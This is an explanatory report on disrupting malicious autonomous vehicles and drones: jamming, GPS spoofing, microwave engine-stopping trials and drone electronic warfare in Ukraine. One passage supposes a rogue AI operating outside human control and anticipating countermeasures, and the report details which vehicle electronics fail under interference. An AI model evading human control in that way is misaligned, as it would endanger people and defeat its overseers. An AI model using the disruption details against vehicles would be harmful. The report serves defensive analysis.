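# Countermeasures against a malicious autonomous system: jamming, interference and other ways to disrupt its computer

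## How an autonomous machine can be disrupted

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person directing each step. Driverless taxis and many drones are examples. A malicious one runs hostile software or is turned against people by an artificial intelligence (AI). Countermeasures are ways to stop it by interfering with what it senses, computes or communicates. They include radio noise, false signals, microwave pulses, stop commands from the vehicle's own operator and a truck parked across the road.

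Much of the relevant knowledge comes from work on related problems. Engineers have built microwave beams that stall the engines of ordinary cars, armies jam each other's drones, and security researchers fool the sensors of self-driving cars to find weak points before criminals do. Driverless vehicles are now common enough that disrupting them is a practical concern. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports more than 200 million miles of driving on real roads. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

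### The loop of a driverless car

A driverless car repeats one loop many times a second. Its sensors measure the road, its computer works out what is there and plans a path, and the steering, brakes and motor carry out the plan. The sensors then measure the result. A radio data link connects the car to the company that runs it.

The sensors overlap on purpose. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, which gives the car a three-dimensional picture of nearby objects. Cameras supply colour and detail, which the car needs to tell a red light from a green one. Radar measures distance and speed, and keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Inertial sensors track the car's own motion. Satellite navigation systems such as GPS locate the car from satellite signals, but these can fade, so Waymo's cars also match what their sensors measure against a detailed map made in advance.

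Software then combines the readings so that one sensor can correct or override another, a step called sensor fusion, so an attack that fools one sensor may not change what the car does. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers, most of them on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, and traced how each error travels from the sensor to the wheels or rotors. They argue that an error matters only if it survives fusion and every later stage and changes what the vehicle physically does. For example, a false satellite position pulls a car off its route only if the software gives more weight to the satellite receiver than to the other sources of position. Their analysis assumes a car with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, and leaves out designs in which one large neural network performs all of these tasks.

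Losing the computer is far more serious than losing a sensor, because nothing else in the car can turn measurements into steering. Manufacturers therefore install a spare. Waymo describes a second onboard computer that runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the first has failed. It also describes separate collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car. Fox News reported in August 2026 that in Waymo's newest design, both computers can run the full workload at the same time, and either can take over from the other.

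The effect of cutting a car's data link depends on whether the car is driving itself or a person is driving it remotely. *J3016* (2021), from SAE International, the engineering body whose vocabulary most of the industry uses, separates two kinds of remote help. In remote assistance, people at the operator's centre answer the vehicle's questions or send it instructions while it continues to drive itself. In remote driving, a person brakes and steers from a distance in real time. A remotely driven vehicle has to stop when the connection becomes too poor, and Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk manoeuvre*, an entry in a European glossary, includes that response in its definition. A car that drives itself can continue without the link until it meets something it cannot resolve. Robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan showed this dependence. The same link may also allow remote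 immobilisation, in which a command sent over it stops the vehicle or keeps it stopped.

The loop ends with the parts that move the car. If the motor fails, the car can still steer and brake, but if the steering fails, it can only stop in its path. Brake failure is the worst of the three, and Waymo fits a full second braking system as well as a second steering motor with its own power supply. Drones have much less margin for failure. Zhang and colleagues describe a common flight controller that uses inertial sensors to correct the aircraft's balance about 400 times a second. Interrupting these corrections may make the drone fall, whereas a car can at least stand still.

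### Ways to interfere

Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver can no longer use it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A jammed satellite receiver reports no position, so the software can turn to other sensors, but a spoofed one reports a wrong position while appearing to work normally. Satellite navigation is vulnerable to both. Its signals are very weak and carry no authentication, according to the Federal Aviation Administration briefing *GPS Interference*, and most devices accept whatever signal they receive.

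Unlike both of these methods, high-power microwaves don't need a receiver or sensor to work on. They are intense radio pulses meant to upset or damage electronics. Wires, antennas and gaps in the casing pick up the outside field and carry its energy to the circuits, a process called coupling. For a sense of scale, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, reports that a field of 50,000 volts per metre induces about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. That field strength is the benchmark peak for the pulse from a nuclear explosion at high altitude. Longer wires pick up more, so the cables attached to a device can matter as much as the device itself. The effect also depends on the device's orientation, its casing and whether it is switched on, and the same pulse can disable one unit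 but leave the one next to it working.

Engineers distinguish between upset, a temporary fault that ends when the interference stops or the device restarts, and damage, which is permanent. Upset can still be dangerous, because a computer that is restarting cannot control a car travelling at motorway speed. After the restart, the computer may also run the same hostile software again.

### Distance and power

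Some simple arithmetic governs every radio method. Suppose a transmitter of power P radiates evenly in all directions over open ground. At distance d the power has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so the power density, in watts per square metre, is

P / (4πd²)

Field strength, measured in volts per metre, drives voltages into wires. It is inversely proportional to distance, so doubling the distance halves it. Power density is proportional to the square of field strength, so it falls to a quarter over the same distance.

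Engineers express such ratios in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the power ratio. A factor of 100 in power is 20 decibels, and so is a factor of 10 in field strength. Vermeer puts the shielding from a windowless building with metal siding at 20 decibels, a tenfold cut in the field inside. This protects the electronics as much as moving them ten times farther from the source would. To restore the original field, an attacker would need 100 times the power, which is one reason it is hard to build a microwave device with both long range and modest size.

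The effectiveness of jamming depends on the ratio of noise to wanted signal at the receiver. Suppose a car is receiving a signal from a mast 1 kilometre away, and a jammer 100 metres from the car transmits at the same power and frequency. The jammer is ten times closer, so its signal is 10², or 100, times stronger at the car, a difference of 20 decibels.

The jammer's advantage comes from its location. If the jammer and the car are both about 1 kilometre from the mast, the mast receives their signals at roughly equal strength. The car may then be unable to receive its operator's signal while the operator still receives part of the car's. Directional antennas, hills and buildings all affect the result, as do radios that change frequency or add redundancy to their messages.

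A nearby jammer has an enormous power advantage over a navigation satellite, which orbits some 20,000 kilometres up, 200,000 times farther away than a jammer at 100 metres. If both transmitted the same power evenly in all directions, the jammer's signal would arrive 200,000 squared, or 40 billion, times stronger (about 106 decibels). Real satellites narrow the gap by aiming their power at the Earth, but their signal is still faint when it arrives. *Proliferation of GPS/GNSS Jammer Devices*, a slide presentation from the UN's space office, UNOOSA, calculates that 50 watts spread over 38% of the Earth's surface comes to about 0.26 trillionths of a watt per square metre. A small antenna gathers about 1.5 millionths of a billionth of a watt from this, and the minimum that GPS specifies is 11 times weaker. Receivers make up part of the difference by searching for a known code in the noise, but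 not enough to overcome a nearby transmitter.

Jamming satellite navigation signals may not stop a driverless car. A car that also locates itself using lidar and a map loses only one of several sources of position, and may keep driving. Nearby phones, aircraft and delivery vans may depend on the signal more than the car does.

### Stopping a car and disabling it

"Neutralising" a vehicle on a road can mean slowing it to reduce the harm it can do, stopping it, or keeping it from moving again. It can also mean cutting the vehicle off from other vehicles and computers so that it neither receives orders nor passes them on. These aims can conflict. For example, jamming the data link may cut off a distant attacker, but it also blocks the operator's command to stop.

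Designers of self-driving vehicles plan for a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue safely. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires the car to stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and road layout. The car should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop, and one travelling at 100 km/h needs about 7 seconds and nearly 100 metres. The car must keep steering and monitoring the road until it stops.

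If a countermeasure disables the computer at the start of those seven seconds, the computer can no longer bring the car to a safe stop. According to SAE International, a driving system can bring the car to a minimal risk condition only if the system still functions after the failure. If a catastrophic event has disabled it, the vehicle may have a simpler "failure mitigation strategy" that brings it to a controlled stop wherever it happens to be. The standard describes such functions but does not require them. A car travelling at 100 km/h with no working backup would keep rolling, initially at 28 metres a second, until friction or an obstacle stopped it.

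A car can still be a danger after a well-executed stop. According to Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), a car on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights flashing plainly qualifies as a minimal risk condition, but a car standing in an active traffic lane may not. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that the usual reasoning assumes less motion means less risk and that surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Neither assumption is certain on a fast road at night or in front of a fire station. Under proposed guidance for the new UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, but the guidance does not prescribe how it gets there.

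### Four situations behind the same behaviour

A police officer who sees a driverless car drive through a cordon cannot tell from its movement why it did so. The reason determines which of the car's safety functions the officer can still rely on.

The car may simply be faulty. In that case, almost everything its designers provided for emergencies helps the officer, except the part that broke. EU rules require the driving system to diagnose its own faults, and backup computers and brakes exist for this situation. The car's remaining abilities vary. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes that some faults call for continued driving in a degraded mode and others only for a safe stop. Jamming or microwaves would add a second fault and could turn an awkward stop into a crash.

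When an intruder has taken over the software of an honest operator's car, whether the car can still be stopped safely depends on how deep the intrusion goes. If the intruder controls the planning software but not a separate collision-avoidance system, the car may still brake for a pedestrian. The spare computer offers less protection, because it monitors the primary computer for failure, and a hijacked computer can run without failing. The European Commission requires a means for passengers to request a safe stop, but the driving system has to carry out the request, and its self-checks can release a stopped car to drive again. The operator can also send a stop command, which will work if the intruder has not altered the software that receives it.

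A criminal may program a car to carry a bomb to a crowded square, and the car can obey every traffic rule on the way, because SAE International's definition of the driving task does not include choosing the destination. If its safety functions are intact, the car should brake for an obstacle in the road like any other robotaxi. But a criminal who owns the vehicle and knows how to modify it can remove the data link and switch off collision avoidance. In that case, there is also no cooperative operator to telephone.

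Finally, an AI may be pursuing a harmful goal of its own. Vermeer defines a loss-of-control event as one in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways their developers or users did not intend. A rogue AI is a system responsible for such an event. The car might carry the AI on board, or it might be one instrument of software running elsewhere, in which case stopping the car would not stop the AI. The functions most likely to keep working are those the AI cannot reach through software, such as a hard-wired power cut-off, if the vehicle has one. Unlike a broken sensor, an AI might also anticipate the countermeasure.

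Telling these situations apart is hard even for people with far more information than a police officer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants playing the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible. On a road, where a decision may have to come within seconds, it is safer to assume that nobody will know who or what is behind the machine's behavior.

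### Four questions for any countermeasure

Because of that uncertainty, the first test for any method is whether it works without relying on the target's software. A remote stop command works only if the vehicle's software carries it out, while a microwave pulse doesn't depend on the software's response. A roadblock falls somewhere between, since a car that brakes for obstacles stops before reaching it and one that doesn't is stopped by the collision.

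Whether the method is safe depends on the vehicle's speed, where it stops and whether its brakes and steering keep working throughout the interference. A method that works well on a car at a red light may therefore be reckless on a motorway.

An assessment of a countermeasure must also cover its collateral effects, meaning harm or disruption to people and devices other than the target. Some of these effects are unavoidable at close range, because a jammer strong enough to block one car's receiver also reaches the phone of a person beside the car who is calling an ambulance.

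Whether a countermeasure is lawful depends partly on who uses it. A vehicle's operator can lawfully send its own car a stop command, but a stranger who sent the same command would be committing a crime. In the United States, consumers may not use signal jammers for any reason.

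## Microwave beams that stall a car's engine

A microwave beam works even if the target's software does not respond to commands, so it is an obvious candidate for stopping a hijacked driverless car. Its developers designed it for police forces that wanted a safer way to end car chases, and for armies that wanted to stop suspected truck bombs at checkpoints without shooting the driver. Since the mid-2000s, American and European teams have used microwave transmitters to stall the engines of ordinary cars and vans, usually from a few tens of metres away.

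### From the pulse to the stall

The controller of a petrol or diesel engine is a small computer that has to inject fuel at the right point in each piston's stroke. It calculates that point using sensors on the crankshaft, which the pistons turn, and the camshaft, which opens the valves. Other sensors measure the fuel pressure and the position of the accelerator pedal. All these sensors send small voltages to the controller along wires.

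A car's metal body reflects much of a microwave pulse, but some gets in through windows and gaps and reaches the wiring loom, the bundle of cables that runs through the car. Andy Wood, a product manager at the British manufacturer e2v, said in The Engineer's *Radio-beam device can disable car and boat engines from 50m* that a metre of loom is "almost the perfect aerial" at the frequencies e2v uses.

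The pulse induces a voltage in a wire, and this voltage adds to the sensor's signal. The controller then receives false readings, or none, and cannot time the fuel injection. It may cut the fuel or switch to "limp-home mode", a low-power setting that protects a faulty engine. If fuel arrives at the wrong moment or not at all, combustion ends and the engine stalls.

SAVELEC, a European research project, tested which parts of a car fail first when exposed to microwaves and very short pulses. According to the *Final Report Summary* published by CORDIS, the EU's service for research results, the team tested a Volkswagen Golf and its components, partly in a chamber whose lining absorbs reflections. They chose a diesel because it has no spark plugs, so combustion depends entirely on correct injection. Spark plug faults affect only petrol cars, whereas both kinds of engine need position sensors.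 The injectors, other moving parts and the data network that links the car's computers were hard to disturb. The weakest points were the critical sensors, their wires and the inputs of the engine controller, where interference stopped the engine completely.

Other developers describe the failure differently. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Making a Ray Gun to Stop Truck Attacks* (2018) describes an American device that makes the engine controller reboot repeatedly for as long as the beam is on. Wood told MailOnline, in *Police: We'll use radio jammers to halt e-scooters*, that the car's microprocessor goes into a safe mode and shuts the engine down. These accounts are compatible, since one car model's controller may restart under conditions in which another's only loses a sensor.

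All three are forms of upset, so the driver can restart the engine when the interference ends. The operator has to keep the beam on the car or be ready to repeat it. According to Interference Technology, the operator of e2v's device fires a burst of about five seconds and fires again if the driver tries to restart. Stronger pulses can do permanent damage. SAVELEC's review of earlier experiments found cases in which microwaves damaged equipment that was switched off.

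### Why some cars are harder to stop

A cable picks up a radio wave best when its length suits the wavelength, and a gap in a metal casing lets the wave through best when its length does. Each piece of electronics therefore has its own resonant frequencies, at which outside energy gets in most easily. In *Multifrequency Radio-Frequency (RF) Vehicle Stopper*, an account of the US Navy's programme, Merryman explains that a single frequency may work very well on one target and poorly on another. Two similar cars can respond differently because their makers routed the cables differently or put the controller in a different place.

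In the experiments that SAVELEC reviewed, the microwave field strength needed to disturb equipment varied by a factor of 50, depending on how complex the equipment was. At the same distance, disturbing the most resistant equipment therefore took 2,500 times (50²) as much power as disturbing the most sensitive. The beam's direction also matters, because a car body shields its contents better from some angles than from others.

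A transmitter that swept through a wide range of frequencies would eventually hit a weak point in most cars. Merryman reports that no suitable high-power source could do this, so the Navy combined several fixed frequencies. Each added frequency makes the device effective against more vehicles, but also larger and more expensive.

These differences also make testing difficult. An engineer who tests a controller on a laboratory bench can see how it fails, but cannot be sure that it would fail the same way inside a car, or that another manufacturer's controller would fail at all. Testing a complete car is closer to real use, but makes the cause of a stall harder to find. The Navy mostly tested complete vehicles, running them on rollers in a reverberation chamber, a metal room where the waves reflect off the walls and reach the car from every side. This is a good way to find a car's weaknesses,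 but on a road the beam comes from one direction and may miss them.

### The American trials

Two American prototypes of the 2000s used opposite methods. Eureka Aerospace's used a single strong pulse, meant to disable or damage the engine's electronics. According to *High-Power Compact Microwave Source for Vehicle Immobilization, Final Report* (2006), it produced a field of about 60,000 volts per metre at 30 feet (9 metres), more than the benchmark peak for the pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. One pulse "killed" the engine of a 1999 Honda Accord. The device weighed about 230 pounds (104 kilograms), light enough for a police car, and its designers tried to keep the beam narrow enough to hit only the target on a multi-lane road.

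A test on a single Accord is weak evidence about other cars, and the developers wanted many more tests. Damaging the controller also leaves a dead car on the road for someone to tow away, and the police cannot undo the damage if they target the wrong car.

Fiore Industries instead used a rapid series of weaker pulses. Its client, the National Institute of Justice (the research arm of the US Justice Department), wanted to stop vehicles without ruining their electronics or affecting pacemakers and hearing aids. *Effects Research Test Report for the National Institute of Justice* (Smith, Trujillo and Del Aguila, 2010) describes Fiore's trial in April 2009 at a test range in New Mexico. The team mounted the transmitter on a flatbed pickup truck and first aimed it at cars with idling engines. An engine stumbled at 70 feet (21 metres). It stopped at 60 feet when the beam was aimed at the front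 of the car, at 50 feet when aimed at the driver's side and at 30 feet when aimed at the passenger's side, and it would not restart while the beam was on.

The team then staged chases at up to 30 mph (48 km/h). The beam stalled a moving Plymouth Voyager minivan from 60 feet (18 metres) at the front, 40 feet (12 metres) on the driver's side and 20 feet (6 metres) on the passenger's side or at the rear. Stalling the van from the passenger's side or rear therefore took about three times the field strength, and nine times the power density, needed from the front.

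This is awkward for the police, because a pursuing car faces the rear of the car it is chasing. At 30 mph, a car covers a 20-foot gap in less than half a second. To avoid the problem, the Navy's designers planned for the driver of their mobile version to pull out in front of the attacker before switching it on.

Smith, Trujillo and Del Aguila also measured the field where the target driver's head would be and found it was within the permitted exposure limit. They concluded that the device could stop cars but needed refinement before it would work on many more models.

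The Navy's Radio-Frequency Vehicle Stopper was the largest of these efforts. Car bombs had killed and injured many people in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons directorate wanted a device that could keep a vehicle away from a checkpoint while soldiers found out who was in it. After chamber tests in 2005 and 2006, the Navy built a demonstration system and used it at a mock checkpoint in spring 2008. By 2012 the programme had tested 42 passenger vehicles and 3 large trucks.

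Its goal was to be effective against more than 80% of the vehicle classes on its target list. Merryman reports how many vehicles the Navy tested, but not how many it stopped. Even a device that met the goal could fail to stop almost a fifth of the listed classes, so a checkpoint would still need a barrier or an armed guard. According to The War Zone's *The Pentagon Wants To Stop Marauding Vehicles With High-Powered Microwave Beams*, the Navy planned to use the beam alongside other lethal and non-lethal weapons.

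Size and power held the programme back. The early demonstrators weighed nearly 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) in total. Interest revived in 2018, when a van driver killed ten people in Toronto. By then the directorate was working on a truck-mounted version with a range of 50 metres and a fixed one with a range of a "few hundred" metres. A new 300-kilowatt generator weighed 400 pounds (about 180 kilograms), compared with at least 6,200 pounds for those the military normally used for such tasks. Merryman had expected a prototype in the 2013 fiscal year, but in 2018 Defense One reported a target of 2019.

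### RF Safe-Stop and SAVELEC

The British device, e2v's RF Safe-Stop, became public in late 2013. It weighed about 350 kilograms and fitted into a large off-road vehicle. The company said it could stop an engine within three seconds at up to 50 metres, and later claimed 70 metres. BBC journalists watched a demonstration at an airfield in Worcestershire, where a car approached the device at about 15 mph (24 km/h). Once the car came within range, its dashboard instruments gave erratic readings, the engine cut out and the car coasted to a stop. The beam also disrupted digital audio and video recorders in the car.

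Andy Holt, the senior police officer who evaluated the device, saw potential in it but said it was "very early days". Some experts told the BBC that cutting the engine would not stop a car quickly enough, and others worried about the device's effect on electronic brakes and steering. The company replied that other ways of stopping a vehicle were riskier. Interference Technology says the device probably would not work on older vehicles, which have fewer electronics to disrupt.

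The publicly funded SAVELEC project examined the same idea and published more of its findings. It started in January 2012 and cost about €4.25 million, of which the EU paid €3.3 million, according to Statewatch's *EU* (2013). Nine partners in six countries took part, advised by police units including Spain's Guardia Civil and France's GIGN. The partners ran engineering tests, studied the effects on drivers and bystanders, and proposed legal rules for police use.

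In the tests on the Golf, the anti-lock brakes kept working and the airbag controller registered no fault. In one frequency band, however, the sensor that measures the steering wheel's angle produced errors. The car's stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, depends on that sensor and switched itself off until the beam stopped. A literature study found it unlikely that the beam would ignite fuel or batteries or set off an airbag, but the project did no ignition experiments.

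The partners simulated more than 1,000 cases with different body models, frequencies and beam angles, and compared the exposure with the recommended international limits. They found that the exposure of pedestrians, especially children, determined the strongest field that police should use. Fiore had checked exposure only for the driver, who is partly shielded by the car's metal shell, while a child on the pavement is not. This limits what extra power can achieve, because the field needed to stop a resistant car may be too strong for the people beside it.

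In preliminary simulator studies with 54 people, everyone who lost only the engine stopped safely, but losing the steering or the brakes led to accidents. The main study covered motorways, city streets, a toll booth and a country road just before a sharp bend, and the simulated failures included weaker brakes, heavier steering and no anti-lock system. Drivers took a while to notice that the engine had failed, but nearly all then moved to the right-hand lane or the hard shoulder and stopped. Drivers going faster than 150 km/h braked, which the project considered potentially dangerous on a slippery road if the beam had also affected the anti-lock brakes or stability control.

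Finally, the partners tested their prototype on a test track, using a steering robot to control the car. The beam stopped the engine both when the car was stationary and when it was moving. The trials showed that the method can work on a moving car, but they did not establish how reliably, because the prototype was still an assembly of laboratory equipment.

The project's own analysts doubted that the technology was ready for open pursuit. They judged it too immature to guarantee an arrest in good conditions, and thought the driver's reaction and the collateral damage posed too much risk. They preferred small fixed devices hidden in roadside equipment to stop cars already moving slowly. At a security checkpoint, the police would have to slow the car first or let the device fire automatically, since a human operator might react too late.

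### A stall is not a brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, and its engine dies 60 feet (18.3 metres) from a checkpoint. The car covers that distance in about 1.4 seconds. If nobody brakes, only air resistance and friction slow it down. Assume that these produce a deceleration *a* of 0.5 to 1 metre per second squared on a level road. A car with speed *v* then stops after a distance of

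v² / (2a)

which is about 180 metres at the lower deceleration and 90 metres at the higher. The car would reach the checkpoint at 27 or 28 mph, almost as fast as if the engine had kept running. With its brakes applied at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit in the EU's rules for automated stops, it would need about 22 metres.

The coasting distance depends on the car and the road. A stalled engine adds drag if the car is in gear, but a driver with a clutch pedal can disconnect it. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity accelerates the car by about 0.5 metres per second squared, which cancels the lower of the two decelerations, so the car would not slow down. Doubling the speed to 60 mph quadruples the coasting distance to 360–720 metres, although the stronger air resistance would shorten it somewhat.

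The same calculation applies to the British demonstration. At 15 mph, a car travels 20 metres in the three seconds the device may need, then coasts for another 22 to 45 metres. The total of 42 to 65 metres can exceed the device's 50-metre range, so even at this speed an unbraked car might roll past the transmitter. At 30 mph, the total rises to between 130 and 220 metres. The Navy's fixed version, with its range of a few hundred metres, could stall a car early enough, but every other vehicle and person along that stretch might be in the beam.

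SAVELEC's drivers stopped safely because they wanted to stop, but someone who intends to ram a crowd will not brake. Against such a driver, a beam is most useful when the car is standing still or crawling, since it can keep the car from moving off again.

### From cars to boats and drones

The Pentagon's programme still exists, but public documents show no device in regular use against cars. A late 2025 fact sheet from JIFCO, the Pentagon office that took over from the non-lethal weapons directorate, lists deployable prototypes and operational assessments as future efforts. The date Merryman gave for a prototype was more than a decade earlier. A budget summary by HigherGov, a site that tracks US government spending, describes work on stopping both vehicles and vessels, but most of the specific projects concern vessels.

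The most recent published engine-stopping tests also involved boats. In April 2025 the American company Epirus announced that its microwave device had disabled four kinds of commercial boat motor, of 40 to 90 horsepower, in a trial at a 2024 Navy exercise, according to Defense Daily's *Epirus Reveals High-Power Microwave Disables Boat Motors, Used In Navy Test*. A boat is an easier target in one respect, because water slows it quickly once the motor stops. The larger contracts are for anti-drone weapons. The War Zone's *Army Puts $43M Bet On Next Gen Leonidas High Power Microwave* describes one, a $43.6 million order for two Epirus systems.

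British police have become interested in stopping smaller vehicles. *UK Police May Get Portable EMP Device To Shut Down E-Bikes* (CleanTechnica, May 2024) reported that a government defence laboratory was developing a backpack device for use against electric bikes and scooters. It interferes with the motor's control circuit, which then registers overheating and shuts the motor down. The device needs a clear line of sight. According to road.cc, Gavin Stephens, chair of the National Police Chiefs' Council, said it could be months away.

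### Electric and driverless cars

An electric car has no crankshaft sensor or fuel injection for a beam to disrupt, but the electronics that control its motor might be vulnerable in the same way. The motor runs on alternating current from an inverter, a set of electronic switches that converts the battery's direct current. A small computer times the switches using measurements of current and of the motor's position, which it receives from sensors through wires. Results from a diesel Golf do not show how much interference it would take to disrupt these parts.

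The closest evidence comes from fast chargers, which contain power electronics similar to those in an electric car. Dayanıklı (2020), in *Electromagnetic Sensor and Actuator Attacks on Power Converters for Electric Vehicles*, reports that deliberate interference can falsify a charger's voltage and current readings. It can also change the signals that operate individual switches, which can damage the charger beyond repair. A moving car has different casing and cables, so interference may affect it differently. The result of a fault would also depend on how the car's inverter responds. It may let the motor spin freely, so the car coasts, or connect the motor's windings together, which creates drag.

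SAVELEC's favourable safety results depended on a driver who noticed that the engine had died, steered to the side of the road and braked. In a driverless car, the computer has to do this. If the beam disables the motor but leaves the computer, steering and brakes working, the car may stop more safely than one with a human driver, because its software can detect the loss of power at once. If the beam also disrupts the computer, the car may roll on with nobody steering, which is closer to the simulator runs that ended in accidents. The faulty steering-angle sensor disabled only the Golf's stability control, but a car that steers itself relies on that kind of measurement all the time.

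Spare computers and second braking systems may help less against a microwave beam than against ordinary faults. If a computer fails during one journey in 10,000, and its spare fails independently at the same rate, both fail in only one journey in 100 million. A microwave beam hits both at the same moment, so their failures are not independent and the calculation does not apply. Angskog, Nasman and Mattsson (2019) argue in *Resilience to Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Is Required for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* that risk analysis based on probabilities is inadequate against a deliberate attacker, and that designers should instead look for vulnerabilities and plan for recovery. A spare in a different part of the car, with different cables, might still survive a beam that upsets the main computer.

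Changes in car design could make cars either more or less vulnerable to a beam. According to *Anthropogenic Space Weather* (2016), a metal body and fairly short cables give cars some protection against the pulse from a nuclear explosion, but lighter non-metallic bodies and lower-voltage electronics may reduce it. But manufacturers already test cars against the radio fields they expect on the road, and SAVELEC's partners noted that the industry could use their findings to build more resistant cars. The Navy followed developments in car electronics because a beam designed for the cars of 2006 might not stop later models.

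A criminal who owns the car can add shielding. If it reduced the field at the electronics tenfold, a transmitter that had worked at 60 feet would have to be within 6 feet. Shielding a whole driverless car that well would be difficult because the cables from its antennas and external sensors have to pass through the body, but the owner only has to protect the parts that keep the car moving.

Nobody appears to have published a test of an engine-stopping beam on a self-driving car. A robot steered SAVELEC's track car, but the team had added it as test equipment and had to check separately how the beam affected it. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in March on a self-driving Ford truck that carries an Epirus microwave weapon for use against drones. The truck's computers have to work close to a powerful transmitter, but they sit behind the antenna and outside the main beam. The public still doesn't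 know how they would behave in front of the antenna.

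## Drones in Ukraine: radio jamming, autonomy and microwave weapons

Developers have tried engine-stopping beams on a few dozen cars, mostly at test sites. There is far more evidence about disrupting drones, because both sides in the Ukraine war attempt it every day. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* reports that Ukraine's forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. Molloy wrote the study for the Australian Army Research Centre, drawing on 38 interviews with soldiers, manufacturers and other specialists.

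The drones soldiers near the front fear most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters whose pilots wear goggles that show the view from an onboard camera. Many carry explosives and blow up when they hit their target. A pilot steers an ordinary FPV drone for the whole flight, so it isn't autonomous, and its main weakness is the radio link to the pilot. Both armies have therefore built drones that need no radio link, and some of these steer themselves for part of the flight.

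### Cutting the link

An FPV drone uses two radio links. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the other carries video back, usually on a different frequency band. Drones that fly long distances often depend on satellite navigation as well. A jammer can attack any of these three signals, and the effect depends on which one it disrupts.

If the commands stop arriving, the drone's software determines what it does next. Many consumer drones hover, land or fly back to their starting point. A basic FPV drone may crash, because its pilot controls tilt, turn and throttle by hand. If the video fails, the drone still responds to commands, but its pilot cannot see where it is going. The loss of satellite navigation matters little to a pilot who can see the ground. Without it, a long-range drone on a programmed route has to rely on its inertial sensors, whose errors grow with time, so it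 drifts off course.

Russian forces jam in two ways, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Large stations disrupt signals over wide areas, while portable jammers protect the area within 200 to 300 metres of something valuable, such as a tank.

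The portable jammers have an advantage in the last seconds of a drone's flight because they are much closer to it than the pilot is. If the pilot is 10 kilometres away and the jammer 200 metres away, and both transmit at the same power and frequency, the jammer's signal is 2,500 times stronger at the drone than the pilot's. The jammer is much less effective against the drone's video signal, because the video receiver is with the pilot, about as far from the jammer as from the drone.

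Pilots make radio links harder to jam by moving to unusual frequencies, using radios that hop between many frequencies, or sending up a second drone to relay the signal. A jammer then has to cover a wider band, which spreads its power more thinly. Molloy reports that a jammer now needs about two and a half times as much power on each channel as it did in 2022 and 2023. Some newer jammers save power by detecting which frequencies a drone is using and jamming only those.

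Jamming also disrupts the drones and radios of the army that does it. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukrainian jamming frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones, according to CSIS. Soldiers can partly avoid this by agreeing times and flight corridors with neighbouring units, but these arrangements lapse whenever a unit moves.

Pilots can also control drones over the public mobile phone network. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched drones from trucks near Russian air bases after smuggling about 117 drones into the country. Pilots controlled them over Russian 4G networks, and an onboard autopilot kept each drone stable despite the signal delay. Molloy reports that the drones destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft. To jam the control links, Russia would have had to disrupt mobile service around its own bases.

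### How many drones jamming stops

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of the drones stopped by jamming in this war. A pilot whose screen goes blank may not know whether a jammer or a hill blocked the signal. The available estimates also cover different weapons, periods and causes of loss.

In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month from all causes. It also reported that Russia had a major electronic-warfare system roughly every 6 miles (10 kilometres) along the front. Patton Rogers, an outside expert quoted by Business Insider, thought the loss estimate was probably too high but still showed how effective Russian jamming had become.

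In late 2024 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, reported that the share of Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones "lost" to electronic warfare had risen to 45% over two months, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. These drones fly to programmed coordinates, often hundreds of kilometres away. They have no pilot whose link a jammer could cut, but jamming or spoofing their satellite navigation can send them off course.

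Russia has since made that harder by fitting Shaheds with antennas that combine signals from several receiving elements to block whatever comes from a jammer's direction. Each extra element usually lets the antenna block one more direction. Molloy reports that the antennas often had four to six channels in 2023 and now mostly have at least 12. The 45% figure is from one period, so it may no longer hold.

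Ukrainian forces told RUSI that the share of their satellite-guided, American-made GMLRS rockets that hit their targets fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8% in 2025. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which reports these figures, says electronic warfare played a significant part. Russian air defences also became better at shooting the rockets down, so jamming does not explain the whole fall. RUSI also found that only about 10 of every 100 to 150 long-range Ukrainian drones reach a well-defended site, and jamming does not account for all of those losses either.

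Military units give higher figures for their own work. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps said in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that it suppressed "up to 95%" of enemy drones with electronic warfare. It published the claim on a day honouring electronic-warfare specialists and did not explain how it had counted. The figure is at most a best case for one part of the front.

### A cable in place of the radio

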